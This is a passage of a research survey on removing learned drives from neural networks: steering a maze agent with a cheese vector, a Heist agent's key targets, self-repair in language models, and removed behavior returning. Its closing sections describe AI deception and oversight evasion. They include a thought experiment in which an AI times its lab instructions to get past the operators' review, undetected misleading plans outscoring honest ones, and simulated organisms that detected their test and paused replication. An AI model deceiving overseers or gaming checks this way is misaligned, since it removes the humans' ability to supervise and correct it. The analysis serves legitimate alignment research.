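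Removing the agent's drive to seek cheese lowered the median probability of taking the path to the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 over 100 mazes. The probability of heading for the top right rose substantially, while the probability of doing anything else, such as waiting or turning back, hardly changed. The path to the cheese became noticeably more likely in only one maze, by 0.005.

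Without its pull toward the cheese, the mouse strongly favored the path to the top right, so its behavior was neither a neutral default nor incoherent. As a control, the team added random numbers of about the same size as those in the cheese vector to the same activations. The mouse's preferred directions became weak and scattered, as they would if it were incoherent. At least in the maze they used as an illustration, then, a disturbance of that size doesn't by itself send the mouse to the top right.

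The figures also allow a rough version of the odds test. Suppose that at one decision square the intact mouse takes the path to the cheese with probability 0.81, the path to the corner with 0.17 and any other action with 0.02. If the edit lowers only the score of the cheese path, the other two should keep their odds of 8.5 to 1. So if the cheese path falls to 0.03, the corner path should rise to 0.87 and the other actions to 0.10. But if the other actions stay at 0.02, the corner path rises to 0.95 and the odds become 47.5 to 1.

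The observed result looks more like the second case, since the other actions hardly changed. That would mean the corner path gained more than its share, perhaps because the cheese had been weakening the mouse's attraction to the corner. I don't put much weight on this, because medians over 100 different mazes can't show how the odds changed at any one square.

With cheese-seeking removed, the mouse tends to go up and to the right, but it doesn't always end at the corner. In some mazes, even the intact mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. In one that the team used often, it heads for the right-hand side and settles at a dead end well below the top-right region. The team at first treated such cases as exceptions, then decided that the mouse has more than two goals. An observer who expected the mouse to reach the corner might see it stop at the dead end and wrongly conclude that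 its behavior had become incoherent.

Turner estimated an 80% chance that the subtraction would work on at least 7 of the 14 versions of the mouse, then repeated it on the remaining versions. It worked on all of them except the first, which had no cheese-seeking to suppress, though the second version goes for cheese so rarely that its result is ambiguous. With the vector subtracted, the fourteenth version mildly avoided the cheese, which is what subtracting too much should produce, and Turner suggested subtracting a smaller multiple.

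A reader of the team's work asked what would happen if someone subtracted the vector from a mouse that always goes to the cheese. That would be a more demanding test than any of these, because every mouse Turner tried had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere toward the top right, and so had that area as a second destination. A mouse trained with cheese scattered evenly over the whole maze might have no second destination, which would make it a better test for a neutral default.

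### Edits that had no effect

If the cheese vector represented a general desire for cheese, adding it should make the mouse seek cheese more. Adding it made no difference in the fifth version but did increase cheese-seeking in the sixth, at least in the maze where Turner tried it, so the method doesn't always fail.

Turner then made a second vector in the same way. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more attracted to the top right when there is an open path to the extreme corner. Turner opened such a path in a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this top-right vector during a run drew the mouse to the corner, even in mazes where it normally stops short. Turner had given this first attempt a 30% chance of working.

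Subtracting the top-right vector had almost no effect on how often the mouse went to the top right, and Turner had no explanation. The vector may represent the existence of a route to the extreme corner. An ordinary maze has no such route, so subtracting the vector would remove something the network wasn't representing.

The team suppressed cheese-seeking but never suppressed corner-seeking. If removing one drive leaves the next strongest in control, a mouse without its attraction to the corner should go to the cheese in mazes where it used to ignore the cheese. That result would be strong evidence, because it would show the effect in both directions in one network. The experiment would also show whether cheese-seeking can guide the mouse from far away without corner-seeking.

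The two successful edits also worked together. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme corner. They were surprised that the vectors didn't interfere with each other. The result fits the additive model, though they claim only that the vectors sometimes combine this way.

Such edits disrupt the network's behavior if they are too large. In one maze, the mouse still behaved roughly sensibly when 10 times the top-right vector was added, but at 20 times the action probabilities became what Turner called garbage. A researcher who used a much larger edit than necessary could therefore mistake incoherent behavior for the effect of losing a drive.

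### Whether the mouse lost a motive or a perception

The most serious objection to the experiment is that the mouse may have stopped seeing the cheese. One reader asked the team why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it could equally encode a belief about where the cheese is. Another pointed out that subtracting the cheese from the pixels would trivially remove it from the image, and that something similar should happen at any layer where the network is still working out what the image contains. On this view, the layer where subtraction stops working is the one where the network starts to plan its moves. The team had tried subtracting the vector at every available layer, and chose to study the halfway layer because the results there seemed interesting.

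Turner replied that any motivation must eventually consist of parts that aren't motivations. Turner used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a place that depends on where the cheese is, including a channel that marks that place. The team also had some evidence that the channels do more than encode a location. Channels 42 and 88 both track the cheese, but each seems to start a computation that favors going to the cheese under slightly different conditions.

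The reader accepted that changing the belief redirects this mouse, but doubted the method would control a more intelligent agent. Such an agent might respond to the same false belief with any number of plans, so nobody could reliably predict what it would do. Turner agreed, and said the aim was to understand how learned motivations are built.

Turner's definition is reasonable, but it makes the result less informative about what governs the mouse's behavior afterward. If blinding the mouse to cheese counts as removing its motivation, then so does taking the cheese out of the maze. We would like to know how the mouse behaves when it registers the cheese but no longer tends to go there.

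Most of the evidence suggests that the edit changed what the mouse perceives. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position, whereas a general loss of interest in cheese should carry over to any maze. Adding the vector has no effect in the fifth version, which makes sense if the mouse already sees the cheese well. The result from the sixth version is an exception. Before the results came out, one forecaster gave only about a 12% chance that an edit could change what the mouse pursues without affecting its general ability to solve mazes, not counting edits to where it perceives the cheese.

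Mini and colleagues tested whether the edit works like hiding the cheese by comparing the edited mouse with an unedited mouse in the same maze without cheese. The mice behaved the same way in two of the mazes they show, but differently in a third, a small U-shaped maze. They concluded that hiding the cheese is a good approximation of what the edit does but doesn't fully account for it.

This comparison shows that the mouse already tended to go up and to the right before anyone edited the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) likewise reports a maze agent that heads for the top right when no explicit goal is present. A researcher could therefore have predicted the edited mouse's behavior by running the original mouse without cheese. This method is useful because it needs no access to the inside of the network.

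We can't use a maze without cheese to determine whether the edited mouse is blind to the cheese or indifferent to it. In the additive model, the cheese drive contributes nothing to the scores in either case, so a blind mouse and an indifferent one would act the same way. Differences like those in the U-shaped maze don't settle the question either, because the subtraction is inexact once the mouse leaves its starting square. A maze without cheese also isn't a default condition for this network, since every training maze contained cheese and the mouse was never trained to act without it.

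A better experiment would leave the cheese-tracking channels intact and cut the later connections that turn their output into a preference for one path. If later layers still encoded the cheese's location but the mouse walked past it toward the top right, the mouse would have lost its drive to reach the cheese while still perceiving where it was.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from behavior or from a model's internal states. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether the mouse lost its motive, only several possible descriptions. But the two descriptions of the mouse still lead to different predictions about the later layers, and researchers can test those predictions without agreeing on what a goal is.

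*Understanding RL Vision* is a precedent for blinding an agent. The researchers studied an agent that plays CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the network's predictions, to find the features that detect objects. They then blinded the agent to some of those objects by making small edits to the network.

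The intact mouse may also have trouble perceiving where the cheese is. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines channel 121, which indicates whether the cheese lies upward. In training mazes, the cheese is almost certainly upward when the channel's total activation is above 30. This no longer holds when the cheese isn't where it was during training. So when the mouse passes up distant cheese for the corner, the network may just have a poor signal for the cheese's direction, rather than a stronger drive toward the corner. That is another reason not to treat the 71.4% as a measure of the cheese drive's strength.

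### An agent with four targets

The mouse has at most a few destinations, and only one of them is an object. A master's student at the University of Cape Town later trained an agent on Heist, a game from the same collection as the mazes, with four objects to collect, three keys and a gem. The agent must use the blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open locks of the same color and reach the gem. Its network is smaller than the mouse's, with 5 convolutional layers, and was trained for about 800 million steps.

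The student tested the agent in a cross-shaped maze with one object at the end of each arm and no locks, so the keys served no purpose. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but its training had made the blue key its first target, and it went for that key first 93% of the time.

The student then added the same number to every activation in one layer. In the last convolutional layer, the agent went for the green key 94% of the time with a shift of +4.8 and the red key 52% of the time with a shift of −5.8. At the most extreme shifts, it more often failed to collect anything, but it could mostly still find its way around.

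According to the student, the agent seeks green because it acts as though it had already collected the blue key. At the start of an episode, the activations are strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. They rise toward zero around each object once the agent has collected it. In one channel, the average went from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a positive number makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and green is next. If that is correct, the agent still has its drive toward the blue key, and its pursuit of green doesn't show that green is its second strongest drive.

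This explanation doesn't cover the negative shifts, and the student is unsure why they lead to the red key. The results also depend on the layer. In the second layer, a shift of just +0.30 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time. In the first layer, the best shift sent it to the gem 50% of the time, compared with 3% in the last convolutional layer. If a shift simply weakened the strongest drive and exposed the next one, the agent should seek the same object whichever layer was shifted.

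Another of the student's experiments is closer to a removal. The student set the activations to zero in three of the maze's four arms instead of shifting them everywhere. All the paths stayed open, but the agent went to the remaining arm every time. Zero is within the normal range for these activations, so this edit is less artificial than the large shifts. When the student moved the objects between arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed ones. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior.

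This result counts against both a neutral default and incoherence. With three targets suppressed, the agent went to the remaining one instead of stopping or getting lost. But the experiment can't show which drive ranks second, because zeroing three arms leaves only one candidate. To find out, a researcher would have to zero only the arm with the blue key and count how often the agent goes to each of the other three. If the order of training determines the ranking, the agent should mostly choose green. The intact agent's choices don't help much in predicting the result, since only about 7 in 100 episodes would end in anything other than blue.

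The edit also acts on places rather than objects. It removes the signal that an arm is worth visiting, so an agent that lost interest in one arm might still go for a blue key elsewhere. As with the mouse, it is therefore unclear whether the agent lost a drive or only the information that triggers it.

The Heist agent uses the same channels for all four objects, whereas the mouse has channels that mostly track the cheese. The student put each object at the end of a simple T-shaped maze and recorded the channels' average activations as the agent approached. The curves for different objects had nearly the same shape, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in the two layers tested, and differed mainly in their level. Deleting one of these channels would therefore affect the agent's response to every object. A network like this may have no separate component for each drive that a researcher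 could remove.

### How far the results carry over

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find and replace the goals inside another small agent, in a toy open-ended environment. The intervention could partly redirect the agent's goal-dependent reflexes, but the agent had no long-range planning toward a goal to redirect. So neither the mouse nor this agent tests the single-search account of drives, in which a deleted subgoal should come back whenever the main objective requires it.

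One agent's behavior also may not predict that of others with the same training. *MultiSTEVE-1s* compares many similarly trained agents that follow instructions in Minecraft. They performed about equally well on familiar tasks but behaved very differently outside them. In one setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. Agents whose training differed by a single flipped bit behaved almost as differently as agents with entirely different random starting weights and data.

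If a tendency can vary that much between near-identical agents, the drive that takes over after a removal might vary too. Turner's results on the other versions of the mouse are some evidence against this, since most of them responded to the cheese vector in much the same way. But each version saw the cheese in a different region during training, so we can't tell from them how much two mice with the same training would differ.

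## How a network can restore a removed signal

When researchers delete part of a language model, its output often changes less than they expect because of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for the deletion within the same run.

Self-repair makes it harder to identify what governs behavior after a removal. A mouse might still walk to the cheese after someone deletes its main cheese-seeking circuit, because the remaining circuits do the same job. Those circuits may have contributed nothing before the deletion, or may even have worked against the behavior. A researcher who looks for components whose influence grew after the deletion could then mistake a backup, which favors the same outcome as the removed drive, for a competing drive that favors a different one.

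### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the first known case of a network restoring a removed signal. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words to the current position. It should continue the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, which they called name movers, copy that name to the output. They measured success as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over many such sentences.

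Removing all three name movers lowered this difference by only 5%. Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues called backup heads, now supplied the name. In the intact model, only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers, and two had mostly copied the wrong name.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that can cope with the loss. McGrath's team removed one whole attention layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts, and measured how much every other layer added directly to the logit of the model's top answer. When they removed layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more. They named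 this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Only some of the 70% came from attention layers contributing more. The blocks of neurons between the attention layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less once the layer that promoted that answer was removed. When McGrath and colleagues removed layer 23 of 32, almost all the restoration came from this weaker lowering effect.

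They separated the two responses with a toy network. One component outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds f:

y = x + f

Suppose an earlier component outputs x, a later one outputs f, and the result is their sum, x + f. Deleting x can leave the result unchanged in two ways. The later component may have been canceling x all along (f = −x), so the result is 0 with or without x. Or it may output 0 while x = u and output u once x is deleted, so the result is u both before and after.

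In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) traced this kind of canceling to a single attention head in GPT-2 small. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

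In the Mary and John task, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head suppresses the correct answer. Without the name movers, it has much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after the removal, and attributed 39% of the self-repair to this head and a similar one. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to the name because of the name movers' output, so when that output disappears, they attend to the name more and copy it.

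### Self-repair in ordinary text

These studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models while the models read ordinary text, up to a million word pieces of it. They measured

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, and deleting the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

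They found self-repair in many of the later heads, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that a single explanation was unlikely.

One cause Rushing and Nanda identified is normalization, which can restore part of a removed signal without any backup. Before computing the logits, the model divides its activations by their overall size. Deleting a head usually makes the activations smaller, so everything that remains is slightly larger after the division. As an invented example, suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. Deleting the head would leave 14.5, but if the scaling becomes 1.02 times as strong, the logit ends up at 14.79. It falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda roughly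 estimate that normalization restores 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Because it amplifies whatever is left, it would strengthen a competing drive as readily as a backup.

They also found neurons that partly cancel earlier components. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, the pair adds 0.3x. Deleting the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x, because the neuron then stops subtracting 0.7x. Different neurons did this for different words. For one head they examined closely, no neuron ranked among the top ten for restoring the logit on more than 16% of the words.

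### Removal as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, the components that appear to compensate for a deletion already responded to the signal in the intact model, in the opposite direction. That response fades when the signal does, and the deletion recruits no new components.

Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal in steps, because an ordinary deletion can't test this claim. A deletion compares only two states, with the signal and without it, and a component that switches on after the deletion could look the same in both as one that changes gradually with the signal.

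They gave four chat models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, statements to judge as true or false. Each true statement had a false twin that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the verdict. If a core neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its twin, with midpoint m and difference Δ = a′ − a, they set it to

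a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

The number λ is the dose. At +1 the neuron keeps its own value, so the signal is intact. At 0 it takes the midpoint between its own value and the twin's, which carries no information about whether the statement is true. At −1 it takes the twin's value, which inverts the signal. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, doses of +1, 0 and −1 on the true statement give activations of 6, 4 and 2.

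At each dose, they measured what individual later components contributed. They replaced one component's activation with its value on the twin statement at the same dose, and recorded how far this lowered the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. A positive contribution E means the component supports the right verdict, and a negative one means it works against it. Between +1 and −1, the contributions lay close to a straight line:

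E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with positive γ passes the core's signal on, while one with negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution falls as the core's signal grows.

Suppose a counterweight has an own contribution of 0.5 and a γ of −1. In the intact model it contributes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, against the verdict. After removal, λ is 0 and it contributes +0.5. The component follows the same rule in both cases, though someone who saw only these two numbers might conclude that the deletion had turned it into a backup. At a dose of 0.5 it contributes 0, whereas a component that switches on late might still contribute −0.5.

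Suppose the core adds 2 to the margin and the rest of the network adds 1. The margin is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 in the intact model and 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 after the removal. It falls by 1 instead of the 2 that the core contributed because the counterweight changes from −0.5 to +0.5.

### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later components, mostly single neurons, and 68 of them had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on. This ratio probably doesn't hold for whole networks, because the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake".

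The lines, fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1, explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in contributions at the new doses of +0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model. This is evidence against sudden switching, but it doesn't show that the response is exactly linear. A curve through the same three points reduced the squared prediction error about sixfold, and the responses level off beyond −1. The data do support a gradual response that begins as soon as the signal weakens, which is all that the claim that nothing new is recruited requires.

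The measured counterweights are less extreme than the invented one. The neuron with the steepest slope, in the Qwen model, has its own contribution of about −1.8 and a γ of about −1.2. It works against the verdict by 3.0 in the intact model and by 1.8 after the removal. In a deletion study, this neuron would appear to restore 1.2, although it doesn't support the right answer in either state.

The fitted line suggests that one neuron in the Mistral model is already active before the signal is removed, but that its own contribution (0.095) and its response to the core (γ = −0.093) nearly cancel. It therefore contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 once the signal is gone, which makes it look like a dormant backup.

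If the responses are fixed properties of the network, they should be visible in its weights. A component's weights determine which directions in the activations it reads, and the core's weights determine which direction the core writes to. The more closely these directions aligned, the larger γ tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment predicts only the order of the strengths, not whether a component is a counterweight or passes the signal on. It also tracks a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks γ.

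Two further checks support the account. The main counterweights responded similarly in versions of the models without chat training, so pre-training had already produced them. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked. However, Ahmad and colleagues swapped values rather than deleting them. A deletion shrinks the activations more, so normalization could explain more of the response to one.

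### Zero, mean and resampling removal

Every deletion replaces a signal with some value v. In the true/false task, that value corresponds to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Researchers choose v, but the dose also depends on m and Δ, which differ across pairs of inputs. The usual removal methods can therefore give very different doses.

Zero removal sets the activation to 0. For the neuron with activations of 6 and 2, the dose is 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2 on the true statement and 2(4 − 0)/4 = +2 on the false one. The deletion doubles the size of the signal in both cases and also reverses it on the true statement, so it removes the signal in neither case. The standard formula for deleting a direction is also a zero removal and can have the same problem. In the Heist agent, for instance, activations close to zero seemed to carry information of their own.

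Mean removal replaces an activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. Wang and colleagues preferred it because later components may depend on a signal's usual level. The dose averages about 0 with equal numbers of true and false statements, but it can be far from 0 for a single pair. If the average is 4 and a pair has activations of 5.5 and 4.5, the dose on the true statement is 2(5 − 4)/(−1) = −2. Ahmad and colleagues measured doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

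McGrath and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda, used resampling, which replaces an activation with one from another input. In the true/false task, an activation from a statement of the same kind gives a dose near +1, which removes almost nothing. An activation from a statement of the opposite kind gives a dose near −1, which reverses the signal. The average dose may be close to 0 even though few individual runs have a dose near 0. Some of what earlier studies recorded as noise in self-repair may be variation in the dose.

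### Second copies, backups and counterweights

With true redundancy, by contrast, removing one component doesn't change what the others do. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the output. If a researcher deletes one, the other's output stays the same.

The invented figures below show how much each kind of component adds toward the original answer as the signal weakens.

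| Component | Signal intact (dose 1) | Half removed (dose 0.5) | Removed (dose 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Backup that switches on | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Counterweight | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

One way to identify a second copy is to freeze the component, holding its output at the value it had before the deletion. Freezing a second copy has no effect, since its output wasn't going to change. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran this test on the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Deleting the three name movers lowered the margin for the correct name from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backup heads lowered the margin by another 0.57, to about 1.7. They are therefore not just second copies, and their response accounts for part of the restoration, but not all of it, since two thirds of the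 original margin remained when they were frozen.

The backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to damage in general. Gong and colleagues scored each head by how much more its deletion mattered once the name movers were gone. This score ranked the known backup heads above other heads with an accuracy of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads whose deletion did about as much damage, and the accuracy fell to about 0.40.

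Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant until the deletion activates them. Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They varied the dose in two of the name movers and measured ten later heads from the same circuit. Seven of the ten fit the line, all of them counterweights. The copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Five of the others were backup heads, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

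The backup heads don't fit either description very well. They were hardly dormant, since together they already added 0.57 to the margin in the intact model. Their contribution also grew step by step as Gong and colleagues deleted more name movers, as expected if the connection already existed. Nor were they opposing the correct answer, since they added to it. A component can have a negative slope and still support the answer throughout. For example, one with an own contribution of 0.3 and a γ of −0.1 contributes 0.2 before the removal and 0.3 after it. The mechanism that McDougall and colleagues found, in which the name movers suppress the backup heads, fits this better. Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads copy names in other kinds of text even when the model is intact.

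Deleting both groups together doesn't settle the disagreement, because a dormant backup and a counterweight can both make the combined damage larger than the sum of the separate losses. Gong and colleagues found that deleting the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate deletions added together. In the invented example with a margin of 2.5, deleting the core lowers the margin by 1 and deleting the counterweight raises it by 0.5, so the separate effects add up to a drop of 0.5. Deleting both lowers the margin by 1.5.

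Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that truly dormant backups may still exist elsewhere. These would be hard to find in advance, so anyone predicting what will govern a network's behavior after a removal could miss them completely. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can give identical measurements in the intact network. Even for the backup heads in GPT-2 small, the best method that used only the intact model reached an accuracy of 0.665.

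### From a verdict to a drive

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on a true/false verdict read from a single word, but not on drives or longer pieces of text. They conjecture that counterweights might explain why some behavior recovers after researchers delete the direction behind a model's refusals.

The dose scale would also need some care. The natural counterpart of a maze with cheese is the same maze without it. With that pairing, a dose of −1 would remove the cheese signal completely, and a dose of 0 would leave it at half strength.

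If drives do have counterweights, the additive model shows that a counterweight can partly replace a drive's deleted signal. The earlier agent scores the cherry 3, the pear 2 and the plum 1. Suppose the cherry's 3 consists of 3.5 from the cherry drive and −0.5 from a counterweight whose own contribution is 0.5 and whose γ is −1. Deleting the drive's signal then leaves the cherry with a score of 0.5 instead of 0. The agent chooses the cherry 14% of the time, the pear 63% and the plum 23%. With a score of 0, the cherry would be chosen 9% of the time.

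The pear drive still takes over, and the odds of pear to plum don't change, so the odds test can't detect this kind of self-repair. It shows up instead as a leftover preference for the old target. A backup that restored the cherry's full score of 3 would be easier to notice, because the agent would still choose the cherry 67% of the time, as it did before the removal.

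## Removed behavior that returns through reasoning or further training

Self-repair happens within a single run of the network, but a removed behavior can also return more slowly. A language model's written reasoning may lead it back to the same behavior, or later training may rebuild it. Whether reasoning can restore a behavior depends on what the behavior was for.

### Behavior that serves another goal

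A network may seek something for its own sake, or only because it helps to reach something else. *Instrumental convergence* illustrates the difference with airplane tickets. People buy tickets because they want to be somewhere else and expect a ticket to get them there. The article uses this to answer the argument that no organism could end up on an airplane without a drive to buy tickets. A separate ticket-buying drive would work badly, since it would make people buy tickets whether or not they had anywhere to go.

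A network that can plan may work out a deleted behavior again if that behavior was only a means to another goal. The agent described earlier, for example, collected keys only to open the exit.

We can test whether an agent reasons its way to a behavior by changing whether the behavior is useful. An agent that collects keys only to reach the exit should stop collecting them when the exit is already open. The Heist agent still usually went for the blue key first in a maze without locks, so it wasn't working out whether the key was useful there.

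A hypothetical example shows why penalizing a means to a goal may not stop a system from using it. Suppose a planner scores plans by how well they serve its goal. The best plan that misleads its overseers scores 10, and the best honest plan scores 6. A developer subtracts 100 from the score of every plan that a detector flags as misleading. If the detector misses a misleading plan that scores 9, the planner picks that plan. The penalty produces honesty only if every misleading plan that escapes the detector scores below 6.

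*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article named after this problem, concludes that forbidding or penalizing a behavior won't solve most such problems in AI alignment. It recommends letting an AI choose only from approved kinds of plan, rather than from every plan that isn't forbidden. In the example, the developer could also raise the honest plan's score above 10, perhaps by arranging for the overseers to approve the work anyway. The planner would then choose the honest plan even without a penalty.

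### The argument that deception will be worked out again

The same reasoning leads to a pessimistic argument about training AI systems not to deceive. Its first premises are that the system pursues some goal, is good at finding ways to achieve it, and would benefit from misleading its overseers. The other premises are that general ways of thinking, such as simplifying a problem or restating it in other terms, are enough to find a misleading plan, and that developers can't remove those ways of thinking without making the system much less useful.

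Training against deceptive thoughts may remove only the ones developers can recognize. The system could still arrive at a misleading plan by another route, because its situation still makes deception useful. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* points out that a system can mislead someone without explicitly considering how to deceive them.

In one thought experiment, an AI sends instructions to a biology lab. Training has left it with a mechanism that cuts off any thought about avoiding oversight. Long instructions take longer because human operators inspect them before the lab starts work. The AI extrapolates from the delays and concludes that a long enough message might lock up the lab for 200 years. The mechanism keeps cutting off its attempts to find the cause of the delays, because the cause is the operators' review.

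A general routine for stalled problems then translates the situation into an abstract graph, with operators as nodes and numbers on the connections for how carefully each operator checks. A search of the graph yields a plan to send the instructions on a particular weekday, after a dozen or so smaller requests. This plan gets around the operators' review, but the mechanism against deception never reacts because it has never operated on graphs. Extending it to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic. The details are deliberately fanciful and are meant to show that each step is useful and harmless by itself.

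### How well the assumptions hold

The evidence is weakest for the assumption that current models deceive to pursue their own goals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews seven evaluations of strategic deception, which mostly found evidence of it. But most of the studies prompted or strongly guided the model toward deception, and none adequately separated strategic reasoning from learned chat patterns. The review rates strategic deception as only weakly plausible overall.

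*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes experiments that changed what a model represented about its situation. The model's preference for deceptive answers depended on what the recipient knew, the persona it had been given and the objectives in the prompt. The experiments did not identify a deceptive objective of the model's own. In one case, a profit-maximizing persona kept increasing concealment even when this worked against its stated objective. Concealment should have decreased if it were a calculated means to profit, so it may instead have been a trait that came with the persona. The argument that a model can reason its way back to a removed behavior does not imply that it would recover a trait of this kind.

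It is easier to show that models deceive when doing so helps them. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents compete in a bidding game where lying can help them win. Without any selection for deception or honesty, Gemini explicitly decided to lie in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%, according to their recorded reflections. When the researchers selected for honesty, the rate at which Qwen's reflections included a decision to stop deceiving reached 90%. Kimi's rate reached only 60%, and it still chose deception 30% of the time.

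The closest evidence that reasoning can restore what was removed from a model comes from unlearning, which is training meant to delete particular knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) criticizes methods that delete facts one by one, because a model can infer many facts from others. For example, a model that has unlearned which city someone lives in could work it out if it still knows their street and which city that street is in.

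*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) applied existing unlearning methods to a model that writes out its reasoning, and found sensitive content in the reasoning afterwards. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines the aim of unlearning for such models as preventing them from revealing the information or reconstructing it indirectly as they reason. These studies concern knowledge rather than drives. The training may also have failed to delete the sensitive content, in which case the model did not need to work it out again.

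The unlearning methods in *Reasoning Model Unlearning* also lowered the model's scores on mathematics and science tests. That fits the assumption that broad removal damages general ability, although a more precise method might do less harm.

### Replies to the argument

One response is to give the system a comparably strong desire to be honest. It would then apply the same intelligence to honesty as to its other goals, for instance by finding and fixing ways its plans might mislead people. This would answer the argument, but nobody knows how to instill such a desire reliably. A system with a slightly wrong idea of honesty or helpfulness might also resist correction.

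An aversion to deception could also extend to plans for getting around the aversion. The AI in the thought experiment would then never search for a workaround, though it could still find one by accident. However, a more capable system may restate problems in forms that the aversion never covered in training.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motivations only need to together produce safe behavior on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters. This is a lower standard than blocking every conceivable route to deception, and developers might be able to meet it. But the essay acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful strategy compatible with its other motivations.

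### Selection without reasoning

Removed behavior can return even in systems that don't reason. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. As *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* recounts, Ofria tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that recognized the test environment, paused replication there and resumed it once released. Ofria finally succeeded by watching for the unwanted outcome itself and shutting it down as it began.

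Fast replication was still an advantage outside the test, so selection favored any organism that could replicate fast and still pass. The organisms didn't need a plan to deceive. Further training can likewise bring back a behavior that developers have removed from a neural network if the training rewards that behavior.

### Behavior fades before the representations behind it

Later training also has less to rebuild if removing a behavior leaves most of its machinery intact. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how much remains. They trained small language models on sequences from an artificial grammar with four levels of rules. At each level, a symbol could expand in any of six equivalent ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six.

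Early in training on the new data, about half of the expansions in the model's output were ones missing from that data, but this share soon fell to nearly zero. For orders of magnitude more training steps, the model's activations still represented the missing expansions as equivalent to the others. When a missing expansion appeared earlier in a sequence, the model could also still use it to predict what came next.

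Luo and colleagues attribute the suppression to the new data, which directly trains the model to stop producing the missing expansions, and the loss of the representations to random noise in the weight updates, which slowly degrades them. The time to suppress the behavior is inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, while the time to lose the representations is inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar gap between suppression and loss.

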